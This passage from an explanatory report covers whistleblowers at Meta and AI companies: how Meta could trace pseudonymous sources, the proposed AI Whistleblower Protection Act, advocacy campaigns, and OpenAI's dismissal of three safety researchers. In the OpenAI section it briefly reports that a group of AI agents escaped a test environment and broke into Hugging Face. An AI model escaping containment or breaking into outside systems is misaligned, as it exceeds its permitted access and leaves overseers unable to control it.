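The lawyers say that Meta tried to learn who Charlie and Delta were. In November 2025 it asked Sattizahn about their identities, and a court upheld his objection to answering. In February 2026 it tried again while cross-examining him in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. A jury later found Meta liable in that case for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, and awarded the state $375 million.

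Meta may not have needed Sattizahn's help. The letter lists several clues that could have led it to the two men.

| Clue | How Meta could have used it, according to the lawyers |
|---|---|
| Details of their jobs and internal complaints | These appeared in their anonymous statements, which the committee published |
| A message sent to DeFriez in 2023 | The Post quoted it word for word, and Meta received the original when reporters asked for comment |
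| Titles of documents given to the committee | Meta learned the titles and could connect them with the two men |
| Records of who opened which files | Meta's system stores them under each employee's unique identifier |
| A watermark code unique to one employee | At least one document given to the committee carried such a code |

Meta has not publicly confirmed that it used any of these clues, but they show how little a pseudonym protects a source when the evidence itself points to one person. Reporters ask a company for comment so that it can challenge mistakes, and showing it a document lets it check that the document is genuine. Withholding the original might not have helped DeFriez much, because the message had been sent to him personally and the sender could have recognized the quotation in the newspaper.

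A lawyer can reduce the risk by agreeing with reporters or Congress, before they receive anything, on which documents they may quote and which they may show to the employer. A congressional committee may find a summary less convincing than the original document, but a summary carries no watermark. Neither precaution removes the employer's own record of who opened a file, which is a reason to get advice before collecting documents.

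AI companies can search for sources in the same way. According to AIWI, OpenAI built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, and used it to look for the source of a leak by comparing them with published reporting. An insider at an AI company should therefore assume that the employer can search its internal records for a distinctive phrase from a news article within minutes.

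### Were the dismissals retaliation?

In September 2025, DeFriez shared the Post's article on Meta's internal platform, and the human resources department quickly removed it. When he complained, his manager told him that the department had apparently been monitoring him for seven months. DeFriez then took medical leave because stress had aggravated a chronic illness. When he returned in early January 2026, his manager told him to stop working. On January 13, Meta notified him that his job would end on March 20, and he later heard that a reorganization had eliminated his role.

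Meta dismissed Sevedge without his supervisor's knowledge on May 20, 2026, the day he was due to travel for a research project. The lawyers say that both men had excellent performance reviews and that neither dismissal had a legitimate business reason. Sevedge was the only person on his team to lose his job at that time, and as far as DeFriez knows, he was also the only one on his own team.

That is one side's account, and some of the dates complicate it. By that account, the monitoring of DeFriez began seven months before September 2025, in about February, which was roughly three months before the disclosure to Congress. The disclosure therefore can't have prompted the monitoring, and his manager connected it with complaints he had made about censorship inside the company. Punishing him for those complaints might also have been unlawful, but that would be a different claim.

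Meta's questions to Sattizahn are also awkward evidence, because they show that the company wanted to identify the two men but was still seeking confirmation in February 2026, after it had given DeFriez notice. The lawyers will probably have to show that Meta already knew or strongly suspected who he was, which may be why so much of the letter is about documents and access records.

Sevedge's dismissal also coincided with mass layoffs. Meta said it would lay off 8,000 employees, about a tenth of its workforce, in May 2026, according to ABC13 Houston's *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (2026). Meta could argue that his dismissal was part of these layoffs, but it would still have to explain why it chose the only member of his team who was secretly helping a Senate investigation, and why his supervisor didn't know.

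DeFriez and Sevedge gave up their anonymity to challenge the dismissals through the committee. On July 22, 2026, Grassley asked Meta whether their allegations were accurate, how it explained the dismissals, and whether it had ever dismissed anyone for giving information to Congress, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). The answers were due in early August, but there is no public sign of a reply from Meta or of a later outcome.

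### The Signals Network's arrangements with newsrooms

Whistleblower Aid worked with the Meta researchers before and after publication. The Signals Network at first tried keeping journalists more strictly separate from whistleblower support. GIJN's *A New Collaboration Sets a Higher Bar for Working with Whistleblowers* describes how the network brought together The Telegraph, Die Zeit, The Intercept, Mediapart and WikiTribune in 2018 to invite disclosures about the misuse of big data.

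The newsrooms took turns checking encrypted channels and agreed not to publish before one another. Sources who wanted legal advice could ask a newsroom for a list of pro bono lawyers supplied by The Signals Network. The organization then stayed out of the reporting. After publication, the journalists stepped back and The Signals Network offered legal, emotional, practical and media support.

Delphine Halgand, its executive director, said that staying away from sources before publication protected their identities and their privileged relationships with lawyers. "We don't want to be a potential weakness in any legal case," she said. The arrangement also helped reporters. Holger Stark, investigations director at Die Zeit, recalled losing stories at least three times because potential whistleblowers withdrew when journalists couldn't offer them enough protection.

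The plan's weakness was that a source might need help before publication, while the main decisions about documents and timing are still open. A list of lawyers is useful only if the source calls one in time. The Signals Network has since moved closer to Whistleblower Aid's approach. AIWI's guide now lists consultations before disclosure among the network's services, and the network also supported Motaung's disclosure to TIME in 2022.

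Whistleblowers may need support long after a disclosure. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former Twitter employee, for example, gave evidence to the congressional committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and in early 2023 told the House Oversight Committee that the violence could happen again without better regulation of social media. The Signals Network says in its 2024 report that it supported Navaroli, but doesn't name the lawyers who handled the testimony.

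Navaroli was already publicly known when Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, released internal documents called the Twitter Files in December 2022. The release left Navaroli's name visible, along with that of Yoel Roth, another former employee who had spoken out. Strangers posted the pair's personal details online and sent them death threats, and Roth had to flee his home. Dozens of other employees checked each new batch of documents for their own names.

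## Joint campaigns, advocacy groups and funders

Whistleblower groups usually keep shared cases confidential, but they sign joint campaigns publicly. In 2025, whistleblower and AI groups made three joint appeals on behalf of AI insiders. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, signed all three, as did the Government Accountability Project, The Signals Network and Psst. Whistleblower Aid does not appear on any of the published lists of signatories.

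| | Letter for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, June 10 | "Publish Your Policies" campaign, July 30 | Letter against overriding state AI laws, December 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Project | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| The Signals Network | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Psst | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| National Whistleblower Center | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| AIWI | Not listed | Led the campaign | Not listed |
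| LASST | Not listed | Signed | Founder signed as an individual |
| Whistleblower Aid | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

### Three appeals in 2025

Twenty-two groups, including consumer, labor and youth organizations, signed the June letter to Senator Bill Cassidy. They asked him to prioritize a federal bill that would protect AI workers from retaliation, and argued that insiders had often warned about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal. They wrote to Cassidy because his committee has jurisdiction over the bill, according to Senator Grassley's office. More than a year later, the bill was still pending.

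In its own campaign, described in *AI Companies*, AIWI asked companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, including whom they protect and how they investigate reports. As a second step, it wanted figures on how many reports each company receives and what happens to them. Of the six companies AIWI looked at, only OpenAI had published its policy. One insider quoted in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* knew little about their employer's procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly."

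One AI company, which Koch declined to name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic was about to publish its policy in December 2025, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. AIWI's public and private lobbying of companies may have influenced that decision. Koch said Anthropic had acted without direct pressure from regulators. OpenAI has published its policy, but the policy sends reports through the company's legal team, which would also respond on the company's behalf if the dispute grew.

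The December letter opposed preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Ten organizations and seven individuals sent it to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate. The individuals included Tyler Whitmer of LASST and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

Transparency International U.S.'s letter *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) argues that preemption would weaken whistleblower protection even if Congress left every whistleblower law alone. Many states protect employees who report violations of state law, but if Congress cancels a state's AI rules, employees would no longer have violations of those rules to report. California's protection for people who warn of catastrophic risks would disappear too. The signatories supported the federal bill but refused to accept preemption in exchange for it.

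They exaggerated when they said preemption would eliminate any safety standards for AI, since general laws against fraud and unsafe products would presumably survive. But they were right that whistleblower protection often depends on there being a rule whose violation can be reported. California's SB 53 was still in force in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) compared it with the federal bill.

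### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats, as the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) records. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. The Act would forbid employers from punishing current employees, former employees or independent contractors for reporting either of two kinds of problem, according to Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*:

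- An **AI security vulnerability** is a security failure that could let someone steal the technology, including a foreign entity.
- An **AI violation** is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. They could report it to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. The Act would not protect a disclosure to the press.

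An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and after 180 days could take the case to a federal court and a jury. An employee who won could get their job back, with double back pay, compensation and legal fees. Employers couldn't use nondisclosure agreements or forced arbitration to escape the law. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* points out that the Act offers no reward. A contingency-fee lawyer therefore wouldn't get a share of government penalties, the way they can in an SEC case.

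Congress does not appear to have passed the Act by early December 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. In late October, the National Whistleblower Center was still asking supporters to sign its petition.

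### Where critics want the Act to go further

In their August article, Sayidali and colleagues called the Act the strongest proposal so far but said it still had three significant gaps. AIWI's longer July analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), supported the bill and suggested a dozen changes.

Their most important suggestion is to delete the bill's requirement that a company failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger. Under that requirement, an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues say no comparable federal law requires both. The law protecting federal employees, for example, requires them to show only the danger.

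Under this wording, the employee in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example wouldn't have to meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, but the company could argue in court that its weak safeguards were an appropriate response.

Several other changes would help people whom the bill now leaves exposed.

| Person | Problem with the bill | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| A tester at an independent evaluation group | Has no employment or contractor relationship with the AI company | Cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement |
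| An employee who reports a breach of a state AI law | The bill covers only violations of federal law | Add state laws on AI |
| A senior researcher with unvested shares | Back pay might not include them | Name equity explicitly |
| An employee on a work visa | The bill doesn't mention immigration status | Forbid retaliation that affects it |
| An employee who goes to the press after official reports fail | The bill doesn't protect public disclosure | Protect it when other channels have failed or are futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious |

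Shares can matter more than salary at an AI company. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but an employee with a less newsworthy case might lose their shares.

Gitau and colleagues also want fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, and prison sentences for managers who deliberately retaliate. These penalties would be a serious deterrent, but they would also give AI companies a strong reason to fight the bill. Deleting the "appropriately respond" wording would probably meet less resistance and would help more employees.

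### Psst and AIWI respond to the OpenAI dismissals

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. That July, a group of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was a point of contact for METR, an independent evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate.

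OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust but gave few details. It defended the decision in a staff memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

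The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their joint letter that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes.

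Scorah of Psst and Koch of AIWI responded on October 12 in a Fortune commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), written with Alex Turner, who has worked at a leading AI company. They pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The three argued that voluntary rules let a company share what it wants and hide the rest.

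The article is a clear example of Psst and AIWI campaigning together, but it can't establish why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company could have legitimate reasons to keep that secret even from a safety group. But OpenAI hasn't publicly shown that the researchers disclosed anything harmful, and the researchers say they never gave its confidential information to outsiders.

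The law may not protect them even if their account is correct. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote on X that California's protections don't cover disclosures to private third parties or the press. He thought disclosures to outside safety organizations probably shouldn't be protected. The federal Act would leave the same gap, since METR is neither a government body nor part of the employer. AIWI's proposed changes would help some of METR's own staff, but an OpenAI employee who spoke to METR would still have to qualify for the exception for public disclosure.

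An insider who wants to speak to an outside safety group should therefore see a lawyer first, even if such conversations seem to be part of the job. OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Disappearing messages can protect a source, but they can also make an innocent conversation look suspicious and leave the employee without a record for their defense.

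On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and gave the company until November 13 to answer. News coverage of the dismissals doesn't name any lawyer for the three or report whether Psst, AIWI or Whistleblower Aid has helped them.

### Why Whistleblower Aid might stay off the lists

Whistleblower Aid has no known public position on the Act or on SB 53. AIWI said in 2025 that it might announce more signatories to its campaign, but there is no sign that Whistleblower Aid joined later.

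This doesn't mean it opposes the campaigns. AIWI didn't sign the June letter either, yet it supports the Act and has published detailed suggestions for improving it. Organizations might not sign a letter because nobody asked them to, or because they couldn't approve the text in time.

Whistleblower Aid is a small law office and may prefer to spend its limited staff time on clients. The Government Accountability Project also represents clients, but it signed all three appeals and brings advocacy groups into its cases, as it did for Dawn Wooten, the nurse at the immigration detention center.

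Another possible reason is that Whistleblower Aid wants to appear nonpartisan, but this is less convincing for the Act, whose original Senate sponsors were evenly divided between the parties. The organization may also want to keep lobbying separate from its clients' dealings with Congress, since Grassley, the Act's main sponsor, is investigating the Meta researchers' allegations. All of these explanations are conjecture.

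### Staff, donors and the choice of cases

Whistleblower Aid presents itself as nonpartisan, but several people who have worked there came from liberal advocacy or Democratic politics. A version of its *Team* page from about 2022 says that Naomi Seligman led campaigns through Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), an anti-corruption group, and Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. Tye had worked at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, and at Avaaz, which runs online campaigns. A paralegal had vetted people for Joe Biden's presidential campaign.

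These backgrounds could reasonably make a conservative insider wonder whether the office would welcome their case. Its best-known government case led to the impeachment of a Republican president, and its recent publicized clients have reported on agencies under the same president.

There is also evidence against a partisan bias. Tye's disclosure concerned surveillance under President Obama, a Democrat. Seligman was communications director for Eric Garcetti, the Democratic mayor of Los Angeles, and accused him of covering up sexual harassment by a close aide. The Meta researchers have worked with a Republican-led committee. Government whistleblowers also tend to report on whichever administration is in office, so a few months of press releases can't show how the lawyers choose clients. A better test would be how many government whistleblowers the office accepted and turned away under Biden,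 but those figures don't appear to be public.

Donors could also influence which cases are taken. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, gave Whistleblower Aid $150,000 in 2020. The grant is unlikely to have been meant for Haugen's case, since she became a client the following year, but it may have helped the organization be ready for a client like her. Whistleblower Aid hired three law firms and a public relations firm for Haugen, along with temporary staff to redact documents for Congress.

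Few small nonprofits can afford many cases like that. In 2024, Whistleblower Aid spent about $2.1 million and took in about $1.4 million. A nonprofit that spends more than it takes in has a reason to prefer cases that will attract attention and donations, whichever party they embarrass. For a little-known client, that preference may be a greater risk than the politics of the staff. There is no public evidence that Whistleblower Aid has chosen cases this way.

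Whistleblower Aid has no known formal partnership with a child-safety or tech-accountability group, even though the Meta disclosures were largely about children. An insider worried about outside influence can ask its lawyers whether a donor is funding their case and whether the organization would share anything about it with an advocacy group.
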